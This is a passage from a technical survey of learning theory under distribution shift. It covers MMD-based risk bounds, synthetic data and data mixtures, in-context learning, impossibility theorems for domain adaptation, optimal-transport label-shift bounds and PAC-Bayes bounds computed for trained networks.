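Shidani and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which synthetic data act as a regulariser. They modify kernel ridge regression to penalise the model's distance from the function that produced the synthetic labels, instead of the model's norm. A stronger penalty makes the model less sensitive to noise in the $N$ real labels but pulls it towards the generator's errors, so an intermediate strength is best. For smooth problems, the number of synthetic examples corresponding to this strength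 grows roughly like $N^{3/4}$. With ten times as many real examples, the best number of synthetic ones is about 5.6 times as large.

Shidani and colleagues' general theorem replaces the kernel model with any suitably smooth learning problem and measures the shift by a Wasserstein distance. It relies on stability, which is how little the trained model changes when one real example changes. The synthetic part of the loss does not depend on that example, so giving it more weight makes training more stable. The bound has a bias term that grows with the synthetic weight and a sampling term that shrinks with it, so it can be smallest at an intermediate weight. The sampling term shrinks slowly as real data are added. If the real data have an intrinsic dimension of 10, ten times as many real examples reduce its main component by a factor of only about 1.5. The theorem also requires the Wasserstein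 distance to be small. For tables that mix categories and numbers, where no single notion of distance makes sense, they suggest using the MMD instead but leave that version to future work.

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, give a related bound on the excess risk (the risk above that of the best model in the class) when r generated images are added per real image. Their shift term is $\frac{2r}{1+r}$ times the total variation between real and generated images. Since $r/(1+r)$ is the synthetic share, this has the same factor of 2 as the pooled bound, for the same reason. Ignoring the stability of training, they find that extra images can lower the bound only if the total variation is small compared with $1/\sqrt N$, where N is the number of real images. For 10,000 real images, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.01.

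No one can compute that total variation for images, but any classifier gives a lower limit on it. If a classifier's error rate is 5% on real images and 15% on generated ones, the total variation is at least 0.10. Kua and Song trained four kinds of classifier on six datasets, adding images from four generators, each trained only on the classifier's own training set. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger lower limit tended to help less. On the two CIFAR datasets, the most accurate classifier gained least, which is consistent with the fact that the gain from synthetic data can never exceed the excess risk of the classifier trained on real data alone. Kua and Song use the bound to explain such trends, but it does not predict the size of the gains. Altering the real images by flipping, cropping and similar changes achieved most of the largest gains without any generator.

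Replacing total variation with the MMD would make the shift term computable. But even with unlimited synthetic data, the sampling correction is about $2.7\,\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt N$ at 95% confidence, because only N real examples are available. This is of the same order as the sampling term $c/\sqrt N$ we have to compare it with. The estimate also needs real images that the generator was not trained on, because a generator that copies its training images has an MMD of almost 0 from them, however far it is from the real distribution.

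### Data mixtures for language models

Developers of large language models must also choose mixture weights, because their training text comes from web pages, books, code and other sources. Research on this problem makes little or no use of MMD bounds. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines the best mixture as the one whose trained model has the lowest loss on held-out validation text. Training a full model for every candidate mixture would take too much compute, so developers use rules or experiments with small proxy models.

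Temperature sampling, a common rule, raises the original shares to the power 1/τ and rescales them to sum to 1. For two sources with shares of 90% and 10%, τ = 3.33, as used for the multilingual model XLM-R, gives 66% and 34%. By the formula for two components, this moves the training distribution by 0.24 times the MMD between the sources. But the rule depends only on the amounts of text, so it gives the same weights however much the sources differ.

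This neglect of the MMD is reasonable because the MMD is most useful when target inputs are available but their labels are not. In language modelling, the label is the next word in the text, so developers can measure the loss on any target text directly. The bounds also compare the risks of one fixed model under two distributions, whereas each choice of mixture weights produces a different model. A small MMD between the training mixture and the target text therefore does not show how well a model trained on that mixture will perform.

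### When the test data come from a new task

In domain generalisation, the model has to work on a domain that contributed no training data. One way to formalise this is to treat each domain or task as a random draw from a distribution over distributions. The training tasks and the test task are then independent draws, much as training and test examples are in ordinary learning theory.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, developed a kernel method for this setting. Their predictor f(P, x) takes two arguments, the input x and the distribution P of the task's inputs, which it receives as a mean embedding. A suitable kernel multiplies a similarity between tasks by a similarity between inputs:

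$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(P,P')^2}{2\tau^2}\right)k(x,x').$$

At test time, an unlabelled sample from the new task provides an estimate of its embedding, and the predictor adjusts to it. The MMD has changed its role here. Since the test task comes from the same distribution over tasks as the training tasks, the bound needs no shift term, and the MMD limits the error that comes from estimating P. If $\hat P$ is the sample from the new task, then by the reproducing property

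$$|f(P,x)-f(\hat P,x)|\;\le\;\lVert f\rVert\sqrt\kappa\;\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(P,\hat P)}{\tau}.$$

With n points, the MMD on the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{\kappa/n}$ on average, in any dimension. The full bound has another term that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of tasks, so having many examples from only a few tasks is not enough to make the bound small. In 2019, Deshmukh and colleagues extended the analysis to more than two classes, with a bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of classes.

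Recent work applies the same idea to in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, with its parameters unchanged. Most of the bounds in this work use Wasserstein distances. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, also write the predictor as a function of a distribution and an input, but their distribution is that of the labelled examples in the prompt. They prove that the output of a Transformer, the usual architecture of language models, changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between two prompts' examples plus the distance between the two inputs. This condition suits networks built from piecewise linear functions, which are not in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel because they have kinks.

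The price is a slower rate. For T training tasks with N examples each and k examples in the prompt, the excess risk is at most of order

$$T^{-1/s}+N^{-1/d}+k^{-1/d}+N^{-1},$$

where s measures the complexity of the distribution over tasks and d is the number of input and output coordinates together. The terms with 1/d in the exponent reflect how slowly Wasserstein estimates improve in high dimension.

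When the test tasks come from a different distribution over tasks than the training tasks, the bound again includes a shift term. Liu and colleagues measure the shift with a lifted Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average Wasserstein distance between matched tasks, over all ways of matching the training tasks to the test tasks. The risk changes by at most a constant times this distance.

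An MMD between the pooled examples could not replace the lifted distance. Suppose the inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability. In the first case, half the tasks have labels y = x and the other half have y = −x. In the second case, every task has random labels. The pooled examples have the same distribution in both cases, so their MMD is 0 for any kernel. But a few examples from a task are enough to predict its labels perfectly in the first case, while they don't help predict them in the second. The lifted distance between the two cases is 1. An MMD between distributions over tasks can also distinguish them if it uses a kernel between tasks like the exponential one above.

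Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study pretraining on a mixture of task types, such as linear and non-linear regression. For squared loss, they show that the risk is exactly the error of the best possible predictor for the mixture plus the gap between that predictor and the trained model. The best predictor's error comes from uncertainty about the task and depends only on the test distribution, not on the model. A change in the input distribution affects the gap by at most a constant times a Wasserstein distance between prompts.

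For the best predictor, rare components do much less damage here than in the earlier example, because the prompt shows which type of task it is. If the true type has a share b of the pretraining mixture, the error from not knowing the type is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1-b}{b}\,e^{-Dk/2}+(K-1)\,e^{-Ck},$$

where K is the number of types, k is the number of examples in the prompt, and C and D measure how much each example helps to rule out the wrong types. With D = 0.5, a type with a 1% share needs about 18 more examples than a type with a 50% share to bring the term that contains b down to the same value. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a small Transformer on a mixture of two types of regression task, and after a few examples it came close to a predictor that knew the type in advance.

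But they bound the gap between the trained model and the best predictor only on average over all task types. For a type with a 1% share, the gap can be up to 100 times the average, so the model may handle that type badly even though the best predictor would not.

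## When a small MMD does not protect: impossibility results and counterexamples

Each of the MMD bounds for covariate shift depends on the norm of a loss function that involves unknown labels, the misfit term η or the joint error λ, none of which can be computed from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that better proofs or algorithms cannot remove this dependence. Without some assumption beyond covariate shift and similar inputs, every learning algorithm fails on some problems, however many labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs it has.

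### Two theorems about what is not enough

Ben-David and colleagues study binary classification. A learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and returns a classifier. They consider three assumptions: covariate shift, a small λ and a small discrepancy distance, which compares how often two classifiers disagree on source and target data.

The target risk is at most the sum of the source risk, the discrepancy distance and λ, so it cannot greatly exceed the source risk when the last two are both small. The theorems show that assuming covariate shift cannot replace the requirement that each be small.

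One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee a low target error. For every ε > 0, there are a source distribution and a distribution of target inputs on which every learner can fail, whatever the sample sizes. For each learner, some labelling function satisfies covariate shift and keeps λ below ε, yet the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The theorem holds for any class of classifiers that contains a few nested regions, such as the class of thresholds on a line.

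The other theorem assumes covariate shift and a discrepancy distance below ε, and has the same conclusion. It applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

A coin toss has an average error of 1/2. But the labelling function in these theorems may depend on the learner, so the theorems show that each learner fails on some problem that meets the assumptions. They do not establish how often such problems occur in practice.

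### Opposite labels on a fine grid

The proof for a small distance uses points on a grid, here with step ξ = 0.01. The classifiers are thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, which predict 1 below some value t and 0 from t upwards. The source is uniform over the 50 odd multiples of ξ (0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99), and the target is uniform over the 50 even multiples (0, 0.02, …, 0.98). All source labels are 0 and all target labels are 1. Since no input occurs in both distributions, a single labelling function fits both, and covariate shift holds.

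Two threshold classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds. In any interval, the numbers of odd and even multiples differ by at most one, so the discrepancy distance is 1/50 = 0.02. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.1 is 0.014. Both shrink in proportion to the step. But a threshold that makes no errors on the source gets at least 49 of the 50 target points wrong. Raising the threshold corrects target points at the cost of about as many new errors on the source, so λ is 0.98. (Ben-David and colleagues give the distance as ξ and λ as 1 − ξ, which is right only up to a constant factor in front of ξ.)

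No better learner avoids this failure. A second problem can have the same source and the same target inputs, but with all target labels equal to 0. The learner receives the same data in both problems, so it returns the same classifier. That classifier labels each target point correctly in exactly one of the two problems, so its two target errors add up to 1 and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. This is true for every sample, so in at least one of the problems the error is 1/2 or more with probability at least 1/2.

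The same pair of problems shows why nobody can estimate λ without target labels. λ is 0.98 in one problem and 0 in the other, but the available data are identical, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.49 in one of them. Redko and colleagues mention a 2019 method for estimating λ from some labelled target data. Estimating λ is usually harder than measuring the target risk of one trained model, because λ depends on the best model in the whole class.

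### What the norm assumption contributes

The central inequality, which bounds the change in risk by the norm of the loss function times the MMD, still holds on the grid. For the model that predicts 0 everywhere, the loss function g is 0 at the odd multiples and 1 at the even ones. The risk rises from 0 to 1 while the MMD is 0.014, so the norm of g must be at least 1/0.014 ≈ 71.

Comparing two other distributions on the same grid shows that the norm is far larger than that. Number eleven neighbouring grid points from 0 to 10, starting at an even multiple, and give point j the weight $\binom{10}{j}/512$. The weights of the even-numbered points sum to 1, and so do those of the odd-numbered points, which gives us two distributions. Their first nine moments are equal, and with Z a standard normal variable and σ the bandwidth, their MMD satisfies

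$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=4\,\mathbb{E}\,\sin^{20}\!\Big(\frac{\xi Z}{2\sigma}\Big).$$

For ξ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this MMD is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The average of g is 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other, so any RKHS function that matches g on these points has a norm of at least 200 million. Multiplying this norm by the MMD of 0.014 between source and target gives a shift term of more than 2 million. A finer grid lowers the MMD between source and target in proportion to the step, but raises the norm much faster.

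If we assume instead that the labelling function has norm at most 1, target labels of 1 are impossible. Neighbouring grid points are a tenth of a bandwidth apart, so the function can change by at most 0.1 between them. Since it is 0 at every source point, it is at most 0.1 at every target point. The assumption provides information about the target labels that the data lack, but we cannot confirm it from the source data. All the source labels are 0 in both problems, so the constant function 0, which has norm 0, fits them perfectly.

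### A small λ with distant inputs

For the theorem about a small λ, Ben-David and colleagues start with a source uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with labels of 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and 1 elsewhere. The target is uniform between 0.95 and 1. The best threshold for the source is 0.85, which errs only on the top 5% of the interval and predicts 0 for every target input.

If the target labels are 1, this classifier misclassifies the whole target. A threshold of 1 would classify the whole target correctly and misclassify 10% of the source, so λ is 0.10. If the target labels are 0, the threshold of 0.85 makes no errors on the target and λ is 0.05.

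A popular remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the source examples so that their inputs resemble the target inputs. Here, reweighting puts nearly all the weight on source examples above 0.95, which have label 1, so the retrained classifier predicts 1 for the whole target. This lowers the target error from 1 to 0 if the target labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are 0.

As described, the case with target labels of 0 violates covariate shift, because source and target give different labels to the same inputs. Ben-David and colleagues fix this by placing the source and target points above 0.95 at alternating positions on a fine grid. Covariate shift then holds and λ is small in both cases, and the learner cannot tell the two cases apart.

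With a bandwidth of 0.1, the MMD between the original source and the target is about 0.95, so an MMD bound would have given no reason to think the source-trained model was safe. Reweighting brings the MMD close to 0, but the retrained model may still be wrong about every target input.

### Overlap helps, but slowly

In these examples, source and target share no inputs where it matters. Ben-David and colleagues remark that one could give every target point a tiny source probability without changing the outcome. This is true for a given sample size, but a learner with enough source data would see a label at every target point.

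When source and target do overlap, unlabelled target inputs can be very useful. Redko and colleagues describe an example with three points on a line, where the outer points have label 1 and the middle one has label 0. The source is uniform over all three points, and the target is uniform over the middle point and one of the outer points. A linear classifier has to get at least one of the three points wrong, but it can fit either target perfectly. A learner that returns a linear classifier without using the target inputs has an error of at least 1/2 on one of the possible targets. A learner that reweights the source to match the target inputs succeeds on both.

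The amount of data needed can still be enormous. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, consider a very favourable setting with N possible inputs. Every input is at least half as probable under the source as under the target, the discrepancy distance is 0, and the class contains only the two constant classifiers, one of which is perfect on the target. As Redko and colleagues report the result, a learner that is to achieve an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ needs at least

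$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,N}$$

examples in total, counting both labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. For black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, N is 2⁶⁴. With ε = δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 3.3 billion examples.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose that half of the N inputs, chosen at random, have label 1 and the rest have label 0. The source is uniform over all N inputs, and the target is uniform over the inputs with one of the two labels. The learner can discover which label it is only if some target input also appears in the labelled source sample. A shared input becomes likely when the product of the two sample sizes approaches N, so the total must be of order √N. The samples can be very unequal in size, and Ben-David and Urner show that most of the data may be unlabelled target inputs, which often cost much less than labels.

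In this example, the MMD between source and target is typically at most about 1/√N, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the small images. Yet each constant classifier has a source risk of 1/2 and a target risk of 0 or 1. The norm of its loss function is therefore at least about 2 billion.

Limiting the slope of the labelling function does not solve the problem either. If the inputs fill a unit cube in d dimensions and the slope is at most L, for some L > 1, the theorem holds with $(L+1)^d$ in place of N. For L = 2 and d = 50, this requires about 650 billion examples. The MMD bounds avoid such sample sizes by assuming a bounded norm in a Gaussian RKHS, which is a much stronger assumption than a bounded slope.

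### When the labels change

The MMD between source and target inputs does not depend on the labels. If source and target have the same input distribution but opposite labels, the MMD is 0 for every kernel, and a model with a source error of 0 has a target error of 1. Bounds that include λ still hold in this case because λ is 1.

Some bounds replace λ with a direct measure of the change in labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proposed one for the absolute loss, with labelling functions $f_S$ and $f_T$ and a version d of the discrepancy distance:

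$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+d+\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\;\mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

Chen and Xia later quote this bound as valid for any class of models, but the grid is a counterexample. In the grid, source and target share one labelling function, so the last term is 0. For the model that always predicts 0, the right-hand side is 0 + 0.02 + 0, while the target risk is 1. The inequality holds if both labelling functions belong to the class.

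Chen and Xia raise a different objection. The source distribution does not determine $f_S$ at target inputs that never occur in the source. On the grid, we could set $f_S$ to 0 or to 1 at the even multiples without contradicting any amount of source data. The labelling term then has no definite value to estimate.

### Measuring label shift by optimal transport

Chen and Xia, in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), proposed a solution that compares labels at nearby inputs instead of identical ones. They developed it further in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026).

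The method pairs source inputs with target inputs by entropic optimal transport. A coupling γ is a joint distribution of pairs $(x_S,x_T)$ whose components follow the source and target input distributions. The input shift is

$$C_X=\min_\gamma\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma\,\text{distance}(x_S,x_T)+\beta\,H(\gamma)\Big\},$$

where H(γ) is the relative entropy between γ and the coupling that pairs inputs independently. With β = 0, this is the Wasserstein distance. A positive β makes the best coupling γ* unique. The label shift $C_Y$ is the average, over pairs from γ*, of the Wasserstein distance between the label distribution at $x_S$ in the source and the label distribution at $x_T$ in the target. These distributions are always well defined, because each one belongs to an input that occurs in its own domain.

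The bound is

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+L_hL'\,C_X+L\,C_Y .$$

Here $L_h$ limits how steeply the model changes with the input, and L′ and L limit how steeply the loss changes with the prediction and the label, respectively. In the proof, each source pair of input and label is moved to a target pair. This changes the prediction by at most $L_h$ times the distance between the inputs, so the loss changes by at most L′ times that amount plus L times the change in the label. Averaging over pairs gives the bound. For the absolute loss, both constants are 1. For the cross-entropy loss with predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, L is 4.6 and L′ is 100. A classifier that outputs only hard labels has no finite $L_h$ unless its output is constant on each connected region of inputs.

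On the grid, every pair has source label 0 and target label 1, so the label shift is 1. The constant model has $L_h=0$, and the bound equals the true target risk of 1.

The label shift is 1 here even though covariate shift holds. $C_Y$ therefore measures how much labels differ between paired inputs, whether the labelling rule has changed or varies quickly from one input to the next. It also depends on β, because a very large β makes the pairs nearly random. A problem with two equally common labels would then have a label shift of about 0.5 even if source and target were identical. Chen and Xia recommend a small positive β.

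### What the estimate needs

Estimating the label shift requires labelled examples from both source and target. The estimator pairs the two samples by optimal transport and averages the differences between the paired labels. If the labels are noisy, this average is too high. For example, if each label is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, at every input in both domains, the true label shift is 0. But two independent labels differ with probability 0.18, so the estimate is about 0.18.

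The estimate of the input shift is also too high in high dimension, as Wasserstein estimates usually are. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the distances between halves of the same sample. They prove that both estimators concentrate as the samples grow, apart from the bias due to noisy labels. However, the theorem for the input shift assumes β = 0 and the theorem for the label shift assumes β > 0, so no single β makes both apply. Unlike an MMD with its sampling correction, the estimated bound is therefore not a guarantee at a stated confidence level.

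Chen and Xia's main experiment uses contest data to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state, with about 9,000 samples from 180 enzyme families. In the 2025 paper, they train a small network on the largest family and test it on the other 179. In the 2026 paper, they train on 60 families and test on the other 120. Most of the estimated bounds in the 2026 paper lie slightly above the test errors, and the label shift is large, which they take as the reason thousands of contestants struggled to predict temperatures for new families.

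They also estimated the bound throughout training on two image datasets, using the network's last-layer features as inputs. On handwritten digits whose colours differ between domains, the bound followed the test error closely. On PACS, a set of photographs and other pictures in different styles, the bound was much looser but rose and fell with the error. In synthetic problems with ten inputs, their bound became tighter than that of Zhao and colleagues as the shift grew.

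The method that the 2025 paper presents for predicting errors before deployment needs labelled target examples, which would also give the target error directly. The bound is more useful for finding out why a model fails, since it separates the effect of different inputs from the effect of different labels.

### An MMD on inputs and labels together

An MMD between the joint distributions of inputs and labels also responds to changes in the labels. For the squared loss, a suitable kernel on pairs is

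$$K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\big(k(x,x')+yy'\big)^2 .$$

If h lies in the RKHS of k, the function h(x) − y lies in the RKHS of k(x, x′) + yy′, and its squared norm is at most ‖h‖² + 1. By the argument for the squared kernel, the loss (h(x) − y)² then lies in the RKHS of K with norm at most ‖h‖² + 1. The central inequality gives

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\big(\lVert h\rVert^2+1\big)\,\mathrm{MMD}_{\text{joint}} .$$

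Like any bound that compares joint distributions, this one needs neither covariate shift nor λ. It also avoids the norm of the unknown labelling function, because the labels are now arguments of the loss and only the norm of the trained model remains. On the grid, the joint MMD is 1.21 with a bandwidth of 0.1, compared with 0.014 for the inputs alone. For the model that always predicts 0, the bound is therefore 1.21, and the true target risk is 1.

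Like the optimal transport bound, the joint bound requires labelled target data. Suppose there are 10,000 labelled source examples and 100 labelled target examples, with labels between 0 and 1. The largest value of K is 4, so the worst-case sampling correction doubles from 0.49 to 0.98 before we multiply it by ‖h‖² + 1. Testing a fixed model on the same 100 target examples, with a loss between 0 and 1, has a margin of error of only about 0.12, but the joint bound covers all models at once, including one trained on those examples.

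Compared with the method of Chen and Xia, the joint MMD has a sampling error that shrinks at a rate independent of dimension, but it does not separate input shift from label shift. A bound can avoid target labels by using estimated labels to compare the joint distributions, but it then includes the joint error λ again. One example is a 2017 transport bound by Courty and colleagues, which Chen and Xia list.

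### Matching learned features can raise the error

Researchers often report gains from training a network to match its source and target features while fitting the source labels. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) note in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that such training is often justified as minimising two of the three terms in a bound on the target error. The third term, λ, changes with the features.

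Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which λ rises from 0 to 1. The source is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below. The target is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above. A classifier that predicts 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is 0 for any class that contains it.

Now let the feature be z = x + 1 for source inputs and z = x − 1 for target inputs. This is a single function of x because source inputs are negative and target inputs are positive. Both feature distributions are uniform between 0 and 1, so their MMD is 0 for every kernel. But the source label is 1 when z is above 0.5, and the target label is 1 when z is below 0.5. Every classifier on z is therefore right about exactly one domain at each value of z, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and a classifier that fits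 the source perfectly misclassifies every target input. Without the feature map, a threshold at x = −0.5 predicts 1 for every target input and is wrong about only half of them.

The original problem satisfies covariate shift, but the features do not. The map sends both the source input −0.25, which has label 1, and the target input 1.75, which has label 0, to the feature 0.75, so it discards the information that distinguished them. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, identify this as a flaw in the usual argument for matching features. The bounds hold for a fixed representation and do not account for information that a non-invertible map destroys. According to Redko and colleagues, the bound that Johansson and colleagues propose includes a term for this loss, but that term cannot be observed either.

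A different feature map would have worked perfectly. Mapping target inputs to z = 2 − x instead of z = x − 1 still makes the features uniform between 0 and 1, but now the target label is 1 when z is above 0.5, as in the source.

| Feature of a target input | MMD between features | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 − x | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training that minimises the source error and the MMD could produce either map. More unlabelled target data would not help, since both maps match the features exactly.

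Matching also causes errors when the classes have different proportions in source and target. If the feature distributions are identical, any classifier on the features predicts pneumonia equally often in both. The pneumonia rates are 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, so a classifier that predicts pneumonia for a share p of the images has an error rate of at least |p − 0.342| at Mount Sinai and at least |p − 0.012| at the NIH. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.33. A classifier that misclassifies 5% of the Mount Sinai images must misclassify at least 28% of the NIH images, whereas predicting "no pneumonia" for every NIH image would misclassify only 1.2%.

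Zhao and colleagues use information theory to prove a more general lower bound on the sum of the two errors, and report experiments on real data that agree with it. They recommend that methods align the label distributions as well as the features. They also cite an earlier case where feature matching failed on digit recognition, with handwritten digits (MNIST) as the source and photographed house numbers (SVHN) as the target.

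Johansson and colleagues argue that requiring identical feature distributions is often far too strict, and Wu and colleagues propose relaxing the requirement in one direction only. In the pneumonia example, 98.8% of the NIH images and 65.8% of the Mount Sinai images show no pneumonia, so a perfect classifier would become possible if target features could be up to 1.5 times as common as source features in any region. Minimising the MMD cannot impose such a one-sided condition, because it pushes the two distributions towards equality.

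Requiring an invertible feature map would preserve covariate shift but would not make a small MMD safe. For finite sets of images, an invertible map can send the source images to the odd points of a fine grid and the target images to the even points. The MMD between the features is then tiny, but the labels may alternate from one point to the next, which makes the norm of the loss function as large as in the original grid example.

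## Bounds computed for trained neural networks

The impossibility results describe worst cases, and an ordinary network on ordinary images might do much better. Finding out requires computing a bound for a trained network. Breitholtz and Johansson (2022), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, did this for four bounds, one of which contains the MMD.

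They started from 25 published bounds for adaptation without target labels. None of the papers had computed its whole bound, though some had computed parts, mostly for simpler models than neural networks. Twenty-two of the bounds contain a term that requires target labels, usually the joint error λ or a variant of it. Sixteen are intractable for neural networks, often because they contain a maximum over all the networks in a class. Searching for this maximum by training tends to give too low a value, so the result would not be an upper bound.

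Only two of the 25 bounds avoid both problems, and one of these, the bound of Zhang and colleagues, has a sampling term that is intractable for neural networks. Replacing that term with one based on the VC dimension does not help, because the VC dimension of a modern network is usually too large for the bound to be informative. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore rebuilt the sampling terms using PAC-Bayes theory.

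### PAC-Bayes bounds and data-dependent priors

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomly drawn network. Before looking at the evaluation data, we choose a prior π, which is a probability distribution over networks. After training, we choose a posterior ρ, usually the trained network with random noise added to its weights. In a version by McAllester, for losses between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance,

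$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}R_S(h)\;\le\;\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\hat R_S(h)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\Vert\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)m}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here $\hat R_S$ is the error on m source examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the price of choosing ρ after seeing the data. For example, if the prior gives N networks equal probability and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, KL is ln N.

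Breitholtz and Johansson use normal distributions for both π and ρ, with the same variance for every weight. KL is then the squared distance between the means of the two distributions, divided by twice that variance. Their fully connected network has about 977,000 weights, so if training moves each weight by one standard deviation, KL is about 488,000. With 50,000 examples and γ = 1/2, the last term of the bound is then about 20, although the loss cannot exceed 1. For KL to be 500, weights must typically move by only about 3% of a standard deviation.

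A prior centred on random initial weights therefore does not work. A data-dependent prior starts closer to the trained network. Breitholtz and Johansson train a network for one epoch on a fraction α of the source examples and centre the prior on the resulting weights. They then continue training on all the source examples for up to five epochs and centre the posterior on the new weights. Breitholtz (2023) explains in *Towards practical and provable domain adaptation* that the prior must be independent of the examples used to evaluate the bound, but the posterior may depend on them.

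When the continued training begins, the prior and posterior are the same, so KL is 0 and the bound is little more than a test on held-out data. With 50,000 held-out examples, γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, the bound equals 1.01 times the held-out error plus 0.003. KL grows as training continues, and eventually the bound rises even if the network is still improving.

### Two tasks built from mixtures

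Both tasks in the study use mixtures for which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. Overlap means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source.

The digit task combines the handwritten digits of MNIST with MNIST-M, in which such digits are blended with patches of photographs. For the digit 0, the source contains 11/12 of the MNIST images and 1/12 of the MNIST-M images. The MNIST-M share rises by 1/12 with each digit, reaching 10/12 for the digit 9. The remaining images form the target. The network classifies images only by whether the digit is at most 4 or at least 5.

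The X-ray task combines two collections of chest radiographs, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. The source is CheXpert plus 20% of ChestX-ray14, 246,072 images in all, and the target is the other 89,696 images of ChestX-ray14. The network predicts whether a radiograph has the label "No finding". Most of the experiments use images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

In both tasks, the density ratio between target and source is at most about 11. For the digits, the ratio is highest for the zeros from MNIST-M, because the target has 11/12 of them and the source has 1/12. For the radiographs, the whole target comes from ChestX-ray14 but only 9.1% of the source does, and 1/0.091 ≈ 11.

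Breitholtz and Johansson trained a small convolutional network (LeNet-5), a fully connected network and the much larger ResNet50. They repeated the main experiments with five random seeds and estimated each average over ρ from five pairs of sampled networks.

### Adding the MMD or reweighting the source

The MMD bound combines McAllester's inequality with the central inequality for the change in risk:

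$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}R_T\le\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\hat R_S+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert\pi)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)m}+\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{m}}\Big(2+\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)}\Big).$$

The last term is the sampling correction for the biased MMD estimate. Half of the failure probability δ goes to the source risk and half to the MMD. The formula has no factor for the loss function's RKHS norm because it assumes that this norm is small enough.

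The importance-weighting bound gives each source example the weight w(x) = T(x)/S(x), the ratio of its target density to its source density. Under covariate shift and overlap, the weighted source risk equals the target risk exactly, since multiplying the source density by the ratio gives the target density. The weighted loss can be as large as the largest weight, $\beta_\infty$. Dividing it by $\beta_\infty$, applying McAllester's inequality and multiplying back gives

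$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}R_T\;\le\;\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\hat R_S^{\,w}+\beta_\infty\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)m},$$

where $\hat R_S^{\,w}$ is the weighted error on the source examples.

In the importance-weighting bound, the shift affects only the sampling term, which more data can reduce, whereas more data doesn't remove the MMD from the other bound. Suppose the target risk is 0.10, $\beta_\infty$ is 11 and there are 50,000 evaluation examples. If KL is 0 and the weighted error is close to its expected value, the importance-weighting bound is about 0.13 with γ = 0.99.

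The importance-weighting bound's advantage depends on a small KL, because the bound multiplies KL by 11. With KL = 500 and γ = 1/2, it rises to 0.42. For a source risk of 0.10, the MMD bound would be 0.26 plus the MMD, so it would be smaller than the importance-weighting bound if the MMD were below about 0.16.

The other two bounds come from Germain and colleagues. They write the average risk of two random networks as half the rate at which the networks disagree plus the rate at which both are wrong. Measuring disagreement on the target requires no labels. The 2016 multiplicative bound limits the rate of shared errors on the target to $\beta_\infty$ times the rate on the source. If both networks are wrong on 5% of the source, this term contributes 0.55. The 2013 additive bound instead adds the difference between the source and target rates of shared errors, which requires target labels. Breitholtz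 and Johansson used the labels to compute this bound for comparison.

### What the computed values show

Without data-dependent priors, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks. Data-dependent priors made all four much tighter, and some became informative. The additive bound was the lowest overall, closely followed by the importance-weighting bound, which was the tightest of those that need no target labels. Breitholtz writes that the other bounds "struggle to remain tight even for the simpler digit classification task".

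The additive bound's lead means little because the change in average risk exactly equals half the change in disagreement plus the change in shared errors. A bound that uses measurements of both changes is therefore nearly an equality.

Early in training, the MMD was the largest part of the MMD bound. It was computed from the images alone, so training could not reduce it, and it added the same amount to the bound for every network. It therefore could not help choose between two networks with the same source error. Later in training, the KL term became the fastest-growing part of the bounds.

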